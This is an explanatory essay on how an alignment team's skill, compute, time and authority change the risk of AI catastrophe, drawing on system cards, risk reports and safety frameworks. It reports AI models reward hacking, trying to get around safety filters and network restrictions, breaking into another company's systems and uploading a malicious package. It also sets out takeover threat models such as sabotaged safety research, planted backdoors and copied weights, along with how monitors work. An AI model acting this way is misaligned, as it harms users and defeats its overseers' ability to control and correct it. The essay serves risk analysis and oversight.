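# How Much the Quality and Resources of an Alignment Team Affect the Risk of AI Catastrophe

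## What does it mean to say that an alignment team changes the risk?

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. It is hard because developers don't write those aims directly into a modern AI model. They first train the model on a vast body of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it by rewarding the answers they like, using human ratings or automatic scores, until its behaviour looks right. But a model can score well for reasons its developers never had in mind. Companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore employ alignment teams to research, test and apply alignment methods.

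*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an instinctive bias from training. For example, a model counts as misaligned if it gives confident wrong answers that survive human checking when it has the information to tell that they are wrong. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance, the paper calls that a mistake instead. Ordinary testing does much to reduce errors of that kind.

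It seems obvious that a good alignment team should make disaster less likely, but the claim has to be made more precise before anyone can estimate by how much.

### What the team does in a release

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay about aligning the first systems that match human experts, describes an alignment team's working cycle. The team fine-tunes a pretrained model and stops several times to audit it, using many methods at once, including hostile prompts and study of the model's internal workings. When an audit turns up a warning sign, the team looks for the cause, perhaps by reading training logs or running the same test on copies saved at different points in training. It then rewinds the fine-tuning as far as necessary, changes something and tries again. Once a model passes, the company begins to release it and the team keeps monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears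 at that stage, the team goes back to looking for a cause.

The essay's own example is modest. Tests on partially trained versions of Claude 3.7, an earlier Anthropic model, found signs of reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning the model was getting the score without doing the task. Changes to the fine-tuning partly fixed the problem.

By 2026 the audits had grown considerably. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety document released with the model in July, covers reports from pilot users, monitoring of the model's use within Anthropic, a review of the training data, an automated audit of behaviour, analysis of the model's internals and outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The internal monitoring caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to reach a service it had no right to use.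 These attempts appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a similar layout, with sections on training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, loss of control and alignment.

Some of this work tries to make the model aligned, and some tries to limit the damage if it is not. Shah and colleagues treat these as two lines of defence. For the second, they borrow from computer security and treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and monitoring it constantly. An alignment team may work on both even if it is rushed, but it will then have less time for each.

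The quality of the team also matters because each round of catching a fault, retraining and testing again favours models whose faults the tests happen to miss. The fewer and poorer the tests, the weaker the evidence that a model which passes them is sound. Anthropic finds it plausible that a team with excellent versions of many different tests could run thousands of rounds without much harm. A team with only two or three tests, and some bad luck, could go wrong within a handful. These figures are an informed guess, and nobody has measured them.

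### How misalignment could end in catastrophe

Catastrophe here means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, caused by misaligned AI. Other writers define it differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, counts extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not cases where AI systems merely hold political control. Shah and colleagues write about "severe harm", which includes any incident grave enough to significantly harm humanity. An estimate of the probability of catastrophe therefore applies only to the definition it uses.

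The threat model in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 starts with three conditions under which an AI company's product could cause a disaster rather than a nuisance. People rely heavily on the AI system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue a goal on its own and conceal that it is doing so. The most obvious place for all three to occur together is at AI developers, which use their models to write code and do research, including safety research.

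Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes several ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe. The model could deliberately do poor safety research, plant a backdoor in code for a later model to use, or tamper with its successors' training data. It could also copy its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to computers outside the company. Few of these acts would be catastrophic immediately, but they would make the next, more capable model harder to check or correct. The end of such a chain is AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back.

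A team's failure could thus come years before the harm, in a release that looked ordinary. A team can also matter without solving alignment permanently. If it keeps the current generation of models honest enough to help with the next, it interrupts the chain of events that leads to the harm.

### Strong teams and rushed teams

The phrase "quality and resources" combines four things: the skill of the staff, their computing power, their time and their authority over decisions. A company can provide one of these without the others.

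In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at the research group Redwood, imagines a developer in a great hurry whose leaders pay lip service to AI risk but do not take misalignment seriously. Ten people inside the company do take it seriously. They have a small budget and very little political capital, and they keep their jobs because letting them work is easier than firing them. Shlegeris thinks that ten such people, if they were really thoughtful, could still substantially reduce the risk from that company.

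Readers of the essay disputed this, questioning its assumptions about skill and safety compute (the computing power a developer spends on making models safer). One commenter allowed that ten well-selected safety researchers might achieve something but doubted that ten picked at random would. Another agreed that some of them would need hustle and political savvy, which are not common in the field. Shlegeris had imagined safety compute at about 3% of the company's total. A proportional share for ten out of a thousand researchers would be 1%, and one sceptic expected more like 0.3%, while granting that a team could do useful work even with that.

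The sharpest disagreement was about authority. Every safety measure requires a developer to give up some speed, money or performance. Shlegeris supposes that the ten can only introduce measures that don't make anyone else's work harder, because colleagues would undo any that did. If he is right, a clever team can still get a good deal done by handling the complicated parts itself. The same sceptic replied that there are almost no useful measures of this kind, though he later made a partial exception for checking records of the company's own AI use after the fact. On the sceptic's view, skill and computing power do little for a team without authority, because the company will never use most of what it invents.

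Time is the ingredient most likely to cause confusion, because a team can be short of it for two unrelated reasons. The team may have started late, with no years of earlier research to draw on, or its company may have too small a lead over rivals to slow down for long. A short lead depends on the race between companies, so it can hurt an excellent team as badly as a poor one. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures largely by how much time there is for safety work. It envisages about ten years with strong international cooperation. There might be one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. In Plan D, a small internal team works with limited computing power and hardly any institutional support.

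The relevant comparison is between a strong team and a rushed one. A strong team has able staff, ample computing power, years of prior work and a say in decisions. A rushed team is small, starts late and has little computing power or influence. Real teams fall between these extremes, and may be strong in one respect and rushed in another.

Shlegeris's scenario describes a rushed team well, but the developer employing that team is also careless. He separately describes a developer that is reasonable but in a huge rush, and a far more cautious one that wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of use, and less than 5% even if a model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. He doubts that companies facing competition can hold to that standard. Isolating the team's contribution requires comparing different teams at the same developer.

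### The effect as a difference between two probabilities

The effect of the team can then be written in one line:

Effect = P(catastrophe | rushed team) − P(catastrophe | strong team)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given". The first term is the chance of catastrophe if the developer has a rushed team, and the second is the chance if it has a strong one. Everything else about the world stays fixed, including the rivals, the lead time, the money and the underlying difficulty of alignment.

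"Everything else" excludes changes that the team causes. If a strong team finds a fault and its company delays the release, the delay is part of the team's effect. Authority is harder to separate because leaders grant it, and a team can't have a real say in decisions under leaders who never listen. The sensible reading is to hold the leaders fixed in every respect except how much say they give the team.

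Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% with the rushed team and 1% with the strong one. The strong team lowers the risk by one percentage point, or by half. Both figures are correct, but the first makes the effect sound smaller. The percentage-point reduction is the better guide to what the team is worth because it measures how much risk the team removes. If the catastrophe were extinction, a one-point reduction across eight billion people would prevent 80 million deaths in expectation. The proportional reduction measures how effective the team is against whatever risk there is, so two people who strongly disagree about the starting level may still agree that a good team would halve it.

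The difference can never be larger than the first term, and it will usually be smaller. Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. Technical barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. If both of those fail, the goals of powerful AI systems may keep them from destroying us, or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. An alignment team affects only the last two layers. If progress stalls or a ban holds, the outcome is the same with a strong team as with a rushed one. If neither happens, a rushed team is a worse problem than it would be if the layers were separate, because the same few people are responsible for both remaining layers.

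Disaster is not certain without a strong effort, either. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the alignment field hardly grows and produces no surprising insights. If that is right, we can't credit a strong team with every future in which things go well.

Published risk ratings estimate, at best, only one of the two risks to be compared, the risk with the team a company actually has. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models that Anthropic had in use in the summer of 2025 and judged the risk of misaligned actions that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after disclosures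 about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low". All three ratings are for one company's models, and nobody has published a rating for the same models with a worse team.

### Why comparing companies will not settle it

We cannot measure how much alignment teams change the risk by comparing what happens to AI developers with stronger and weaker teams, because no AI catastrophe has occurred. Even if one did, the harm would not fall only on developers with weaker teams, since extinction would also kill the staff of careful developers.

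One could use a proxy, such as the number of incidents or failed audits, but the results would be confounded, because other factors affect both the alignment team and the outcome. Leaders who take misalignment seriously hire better people and give them more computing power. Those leaders would also be quicker to hold back a dangerous model, whoever was on the team. A rich company with a long lead can both fund a large team and release its models slowly. Shlegeris had talked to many people who left leading AI companies for reasons connected with a lack of caution there. Most, in his experience, had found the work very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. A careless company may therefore have a weak team because it is careless. A simple comparison of companies would then attribute to the team a difference in outcomes that was due to the leaders' caution.

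Other distortions make a strong team's effect look smaller than it is. A strong team finds more problems because it looks harder. The reward hacking in Claude 3.7 is on record because people tested half-trained versions and wrote down what they saw, whereas ten overworked people elsewhere might record no problems at all. Good work also spreads to other companies. *Putting up Bumpers* calls for sharing lessons with other developers, and Shlegeris wants outsiders to produce research that his ten people could use. Where that happens, the strong team's work makes the rushed team's model safer too, and the gap between the two companies shrinks because the work was valuable. There is no good reason to expect the errors in the two directions to cancel out.

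Researchers are left with indirect methods. They can run tests on AI models, for instance by making one misaligned on purpose and measuring how well a method corrects it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* likens this approach to biologists' use of fruit flies. Researchers can also ask experts to judge the probability of catastrophe under strong and weak alignment efforts, which estimates the right quantity but relies on opinion. Or they can build a formal model, in which they assume how staff, computing power and time affect the risk and then calculate the difference.

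## What staff, computing power and authority do alignment teams have?

AI developers publish very few of the realistic starting values that a formal model needs. The best figure for computing power comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research.

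### What Anthropic counted as safety

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, Anthropic calls its estimate conservative because it excluded work that advanced both safety and capability from its safety total. For example, training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it more honest but also a better programmer, so the experiment would probably fall outside the 6%. If another 10% of research compute (an invented number) had gone to such mixed projects, 16% would have gone to work with some benefit for safety.

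Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that screen conversations for misuse. That omission matters less here, because classifiers mostly guard against dangerous users rather than misaligned models.

But the 6% is a minimum for all safety research, so the share for alignment alone could be lower. Anthropic's safety researchers include a red team that looks for dangerous capabilities and a group that works on safeguards against misuse, and some of the 6% presumably went to them. The figure also covers only one week, and the percentage can change a lot when a large training run starts or finishes, even if the alignment team's work stays the same.

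Anthropic gave a second figure of about 12%, which covers only the research and development that AI carries out. The two figures may differ because large training runs use so much compute and would weigh more heavily in the broader total. Anthropic also says that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share of compute is a poor guide to the share of effort. For example, a team studying the internals of a finished model doesn't have to retrain it.

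A small share can still be a lot of computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. We can't apply the 6% share to the whole amount, because it includes the cost of serving customers. But even if research and development took only a fifth of the money, 6% of that would be about $480 million a year, more than Anthropic's whole compute bill in 2023. The team is very well equipped by the standards of three years ago, but it is harder to say whether it is well equipped for the models it now has to align, since the same budget has also paid for those models to grow.

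### Why a monitoring overhead is not a research budget

OpenAI's most recent number looks more generous. In August 2026 the company announced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers (Constantin, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

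The two companies are measuring different things. OpenAI's 20% is the extra compute used to monitor AI agents, and alignment researchers can't use it for experiments. The amount grows with the agents' work. If the agents use 100 units of compute, the monitor uses about 20 more, and if they use 200, it uses about 40.

The percentage also applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. If that work used a tenth of the company's computing power, the overhead would add 2% to the total.

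OpenAI described an earlier monitor, for the coding agents its staff use, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies on safety. The monitor alerts staff to actions that may go against the user's intent or break company policy. It can be expensive to run because it is a frontier-class reasoning model that works at maximum effort and reads an agent's full conversation, including its written reasoning and tool use.

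Monitoring can reduce risk, and accepting a 20% safety overhead on its most valuable work is a real sacrifice for a company. But a developer could accept that overhead without employing anyone to find out why its models misbehave, or fund a large research team and monitor very little. A model of the team's effect should therefore count the overhead among the safety measures the company has agreed to use, and the 6% among the team's resources.

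### OpenAI's 20% pledge and the end of its teams

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute "to date", a fixed amount that becomes a smaller share of the company's total as the company grows. Josh You finds that OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. If its computing power had grown at that rate from mid-2023, the promised fifth would have equalled about 7% of the total by mid-2024, 2% by mid-2025 and less than 1% by mid-2026. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, which would have been a far bigger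 commitment.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had existed for less than a year. Leike wrote that his group had been "struggling for compute" and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported the same month that the team never received close to the compute it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

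OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

Salib, a law professor, thinks the best explanation is that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He finds it implausible that the team had become unnecessary and its leaders were clinging to an obsolete division, because both men could easily have moved to equally well-paid work on making AI more capable. Even if the company had honestly changed its mind about the danger, he thinks closing the team ten months after treating its subject as a threat to humanity would still be "wildly irresponsible".

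This is a good argument against the idea that the problem had gone away. It does less to rebut OpenAI's own account, that other teams would carry on the work. The company did keep people on the subject, and its answers for the 2026 Index list subteams for interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), oversight and control, alignment evaluations, and work against scheming. But the closure ended an arrangement in which a named team had a specified budget. Because OpenAI had promised that budget publicly, outsiders could understand Leike's complaint that he was short of compute.

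OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, when it had six or seven members. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist, and the others moved to different jobs. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation and described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If that description is right, Mission Alignment was not an alignment team in the sense used here, and we can learn little from its closure about technical work on misalignment.

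OpenAI later merged safety into its research organisation, continuing the approach it had defended in 2024. Alignment researchers who work beside the people training a model can see problems early and may find it easier to get a fix adopted. But their compute and staff then come out of the same budget as capability research, under managers responsible for both. Outsiders will find it harder to tell if safety's share falls, and it may be nobody's job to object.

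### How many people there are

The Future of Life Institute also asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff they had in teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, such as alignment, interpretability and testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one company gave a number.

| Developer | Safety teams it named | Technical staff | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards and others | No number | B |
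| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with several subteams | No number | C |
| Google DeepMind | None | No number | C- |
| Meta | Preparedness, red teaming and alignment; AI security | No number | D+ |
| xAI | Did not return the survey | No number | F |
| Z.ai (China) | Safety Center | More than 10 | F |

Even Z.ai's figure does not count alignment researchers, since the company says its Safety Center works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and building classifiers. The Index reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two other leading Chinese developers, did not return the survey either, although the Index says Alibaba has a safety team for its Qwen models and a separate security team.

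Without headcounts, it is impossible to tell from public evidence whether, for example, Google DeepMind has a larger alignment team than Anthropic. Even if the companies were willing to count, it would not be simple, because a person who splits the week evenly between building monitoring tools and improving a coding product could be counted as one safety researcher, half of one or none.

Anthropic's September release gives a rough idea of how few staff there are to review the work of its AI agents. One system checks the agents' actions before they happen. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions from August that Anthropic analysed. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. A human reviewer sees the 50 or so with the highest priority, which is about one in 2,000, and oversight of the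 rest depends on how well the automated sorting works.

Anthropic would need 2,000 times as much human review as it has now to read every flagged transcript. Leaving most of them unread may be sensible if nearly all the flags are harmless. But a team in this position relies heavily on its tools, and adding a few reviewers would not change that.

### Who can hold back a release

The governance grades in the table measure a team's authority only indirectly, since they cover a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers. The panel's comments on each company are more useful, and so are the companies' safety frameworks, which set out what each company will do as its models become more dangerous.

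OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee can reverse it. The Index recommends removing the leaders' power to override the group. At Anthropic, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025 left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board. Neither company's policy gives a veto to the alignment team, which produces evidence that other people weigh against the downsides of waiting.

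The panel could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of senior executives, and it recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a breach of the company's risk thresholds to a decision about release, so an alarming test result might not require anyone to act. Meta has published a framework, but the panel wanted a way to audit it. Z.ai has published neither a framework nor an account of who decides.

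A team's authority also depends on when it sees the evidence. OpenAI told the institute that outside safety testers finished testing its model only after the company had deployed it broadly in-house. That order makes little difference to the risk of harm to customers, but it could be a serious weakness for misalignment, because a model that writes the company's code and helps with its research has the kind of access Anthropic warns about in its threat model. A team that can delay only the public release would be too late to prevent that access.

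Constantin reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, while it strengthened the security of its research systems and tested them with attacks. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. This came after OpenAI models under test had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a new model had done so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of cyber risk. The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders are able to halt work even when this sets the company back considerably. It is weaker evidence of the alignment team's authority, because almost any management would have had reason to stop after a public break-in. A delay that an alignment team secured because of an ambiguous warning sign would be better evidence.

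The Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger thresholds, and that some now make a pause conditional on what competitors do. Without such a pledge to cite, an alignment team that wants a pause has to persuade management afresh each time.

Staff who can't block a release may still be able to warn someone outside the company. OpenAI told the institute that it has no written policy requiring it to notify any external body when tests put a model above the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments then, and Z.ai reported a policy of notifying its regulator. The panel thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent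 in other ways. The extent of OpenAI's protection for dissenting staff has been in dispute since it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

### Making companies disclose the split

Compute is probably the easiest of the three resources for outsiders to check. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). The company plans to let independent evaluators check its measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. It describes the measurements as prototypes, and nobody can yet compare them across companies because there is no common method.

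*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for AI companies to report how they use their computing power. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, recording the hours, the type of chip and the person or AI agent responsible. It would convert the hours to a common unit and sort the jobs into categories, including capability research, other research, safeguard classifiers and serving customers. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects it had classed as having no capability benefit.

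Their example of such a disclosure uses invented numbers. Capability research takes 64% of all compute, other research takes 4%, and classifiers take another 4%. Other research therefore uses about 6% of the compute for the two research categories combined, which is close to Anthropic's real figure. Shlegeris's 3% for a small internal team was a share of a company's total compute, so it is comparable to the 4% here, not the 6%.

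The scheme's main purpose is to slow AI progress by capping capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), who announced it on their blog, suggest a cap of 15% of compute and illustrate how a company might use the compute this freed. In a milder example, capability research falls to 19% of compute and other research rises from 4% to 11%. An alignment team could therefore gain a great deal of compute from limits on capability research, if it had enough people and ideas to use it.

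All of this depends on telling safety research from capability research, which has historically been hard. Leike, who led Superalignment, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model on human ratings. It is an alignment method, since it makes a model do more of what people want. Salib notes that it also gets credit for making language models useful as chatbots, and few capability projects seem to have done more for the industry.

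Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can track which work will actually improve capabilities. They want one that reasonable experts could apply consistently and that companies could not easily escape by relabelling their projects. They say the simplest solution would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but they reject it, partly because they think companies should be free to spend their remaining compute on safety. They would still rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else.

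That preference makes sense for a cap. But when used to measure an alignment team's resources, it leaves any project with a substantial benefit on both sides out of the safety total, much as happened in Anthropic's estimate. A company that wants to look responsible has the opposite incentive, to count every mixed project as safety. It would be better to report mixed work separately, so that readers can see both the strict total and the generous one.

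Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, and they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the error is tolerable for checking whether capability research has fallen from 64% to 20%, but too large for checking whether safety research has fallen from 4% to 2%. The random sample of projects might be more useful for checking safety research, since a knowledgeable reader could judge how many of 30 project descriptions had anything to do with alignment.

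## What could a strong team do that a rushed one could not?

An AI company about to train a new model could have a strong alignment team or a rushed one. With everything else the same, the difference between the teams can start to matter long before there is a finished model to test.

### Shaping the training

Fine-tuning rewards a model on many tasks, and any task with a careless scoring rule may teach it to cheat. A strong team has enough people to check these rules in advance and the authority to get a bad one changed, even if the change lowers the model's score on a programming benchmark by a few points. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work of this kind, which the company expanded after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of training for its most capable models. It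 is also improving the models that score behaviour, so that they detect unsafe actions in more kinds of task, and training its AI to be more honest about what it has done. A rushed team would probably first see the model when its training was nearly finished, and would then have to correct habits that it might have prevented.

Part of the work is making sure the company trains the model as planned. Modern models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is a good place to look for bad intentions. Shah and colleagues suggest not using what a monitor finds to reward or punish the model in training, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Anthropic did something close to this by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed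 the chain of thought of one model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the training signal in about 8% of episodes. This was at least the second independent such incident at Anthropic, and OpenAI has made the same mistake with some of its recent models.

Neither company is short of money or talent, so these evidently aren't enough to prevent such errors. Preventing them takes dull checks on every training run, which a team that is behind schedule will be tempted to skip. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses the term "operational excellence theory" for Dario Amodei's view that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and complains that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, the quality of the team matters a great deal, but the 8% is evidence that it is hard to get everyone to do their job.

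### Finding the faults that remain

In Anthropic's 2025 bumpers proposal, the researcher Sam Bowman assumes that some attempts at alignment will fail and that nobody can reliably predict which. The name comes from the bumpers that keep a badly aimed bowling ball out of the gutter. Bowman wants half a dozen or so largely independent ways to detect misalignment, because he doesn't trust any one of them. To get past them all, a model would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the parts of its internal workings that people can read, and tell real opportunities to do harm from the many fake ones set up by testers. He expects that no model at roughly the level of a human expert could do all this at once.

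Bowman wants the company to build each of these tests to the standard of a serious production system. That takes engineers and time, and a rushed team would probably have two or three such tests at most.

A strong team can also check whether its safety tests work. Under Bowman's plan, some researchers learn exactly which tests a model will face, then build a misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the team knows where its tests are weak. Failure is only mildly reassuring, because a model can be misaligned in many ways and the researchers will have tried only a few. A team struggling to run its ordinary tests before the release date is unlikely to attempt this.

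A rushed team will probably also use well-known public tests, since it has no time to write its own. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) explains why that could be a poor choice. A defeat device is car software that recognises an emissions test and makes the engine run cleaner during it. AI developers adjust each new generation of models to score well on the best-known tests, so the whole field is selecting for models that pass them, and the scores gradually stop measuring what the tests were meant to measure. The tests could therefore already be unreliable when a rushed team first uses them.

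A strong team can write new tests after training ends, so that the model cannot have trained on them. OpenAI did this for some of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. It clarified this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, and added that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings.

Early access to a model can save a team a lot of effort. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studies a fairly mild fault, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. The researchers tried to identify the fifth of their questions on which a finished model gave in most under pressure. For one large open model, Tülu 3, a list based on an earlier stage of its own fine-tuning was 90% correct. A list based on a sibling model, trained from the same starting point, was at best 50% correct, and a random choice would be about 20% correct.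 A team with few auditors could therefore concentrate on the right questions, provided that it had the earlier versions and time to test them. More dangerous faults might not show up so early, especially if the model were trying to hide them.

### Tracing the cause and training again

When a model fails a test, the quickest fix is to train it on similar cases until it passes, but this may only hide the problem. Bowman wants the team to find out what caused the failure. In easy cases, the cause is a bad scoring rule or a batch of poorly labelled data. In hard cases, each new attempt at a fix could mean throwing away much of an expensive fine-tuning run, so the team needs computing power and permission to use it.

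The warning may also be unclear, because there is no sharp line between a model's mistakes and a deliberate pattern of bad behaviour. Bowman thinks a team should react if well-informed experts come to believe the model is less aligned than they expected, or that it has a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. A strong team can run small experiments to settle the question that a rushed team would have to guess at.

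Even a well-equipped team can underestimate a warning. Anthropic examined several cybersecurity incidents in which its models had behaved recklessly or disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Anthropic had described milder forms of this behaviour in earlier system cards, so it had already found the fault, or something like it, but had not removed it.

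A rushed team may have time for only one or two attempts at training an aligned model. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has an even chance of success, that tests catch 90% of misaligned models and never raise a false alarm, and that the company releases the last version even if it fails the tests. With one attempt, the released model is misaligned half the time, so testing makes no difference. With two attempts, the team has a 45% chance of catching a misaligned first model and trying again, which lowers the risk to about 28%.

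| Attempts at training | Risk if tests catch 50% of misaligned models | Risk if tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 38% | 28% |
| 5 | 33% | 11% |
| No limit | 33% | 9% |

Good tests help this company a great deal if it has five attempts, but not at all if it has only one. With poor tests, attempts after the second hardly help, because the team never sends back the misaligned models that pass its tests.

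These results change if the team has real authority over releases. If the leaders agree never to release a model that has failed its latest test, then with the better tests a released model is misaligned 9% of the time, however few attempts the team had. But the company has nothing to release 45% of the time after one attempt and 20% of the time after two. Authority over releases can therefore make up for a shortage of time, if the leaders will accept the delays.

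The example assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. In real training, a team that finds the cause of a fault improves its odds on the next attempt, but may otherwise reproduce the fault every time. The example also assumes that the tests remain as good, although repeated use weakens them. Bowman would therefore like to bring in new tests late in the process if a team needs many rounds.

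More attempts also help a team discover that its whole approach is failing. If a model keeps failing in the same way, Bowman wants the team to change its plans and explain as well as it can why alignment looks intractable. Two failures are poor evidence for such a drastic conclusion. In the example with the better tests, bad luck would produce two failures in a row about 20% of the time, but five in a row only about 2%.

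Some people distrust the method of finding faults and fixing them. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* objects that safeguards which hold for a slightly stronger model may break down once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. It argues that solving that problem takes deep, integrated thought, which in the past has taken people decades. If so, a rushed team needs time to think more than it needs a few extra rounds of testing, and even a strong team may not have enough time. Bowman partly agrees. He proposes his method for early systems at about human level and expects it to become less reliable for systems that reason much better than people do. He hopes the early systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

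### Safeguards on a model in use

If a misaligned model gets through, the team can still limit what it can do. OpenAI's new monitoring system shows the kind of effort this takes. Simple detectors continuously monitor the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

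This arrangement requires people on call at all hours who understand the systems well enough to judge an alert, and managers who will not overrule them when they stop valuable work. It also requires monitoring a wide range of work. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it thought most dangerous and did not watch every training run in which a model used tools.

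A rushed team couldn't run such a system around the clock, but it could install a simpler monitor that somebody else had designed. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that a company could quickly add to its existing training and operations. If people do this research early enough, it reduces the disadvantage of a team that starts late. That team will still have less time to learn how its own company's systems work and to find where a general-purpose safeguard doesn't fit them.

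### Evidence that persuades leaders to wait

Leaders are more likely to delay a model if the team can show them why they should. Anthropic wrote a formal risk report for Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld some passages from the public, but showed them to an internal Stress-Testing Team and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. Both groups were to comment on whether the company had been right to withhold them. A small team would have to write its case and also look for weaknesses in it, with a launch date approaching.

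In a later essay, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris says such evidence is most likely to work on leaders who share the team's values but doubt that the danger is real. If it convinces them, they do what the team wants and are grateful to the team. But he expects the evidence about misalignment to be confusing enough that companies can partly discredit it. A skilled team might overcome this with a demonstration that is hard to explain away. Staff can also bargain, for instance by threatening to leave, and a team has more bargaining power if the company would find it hard to replace.

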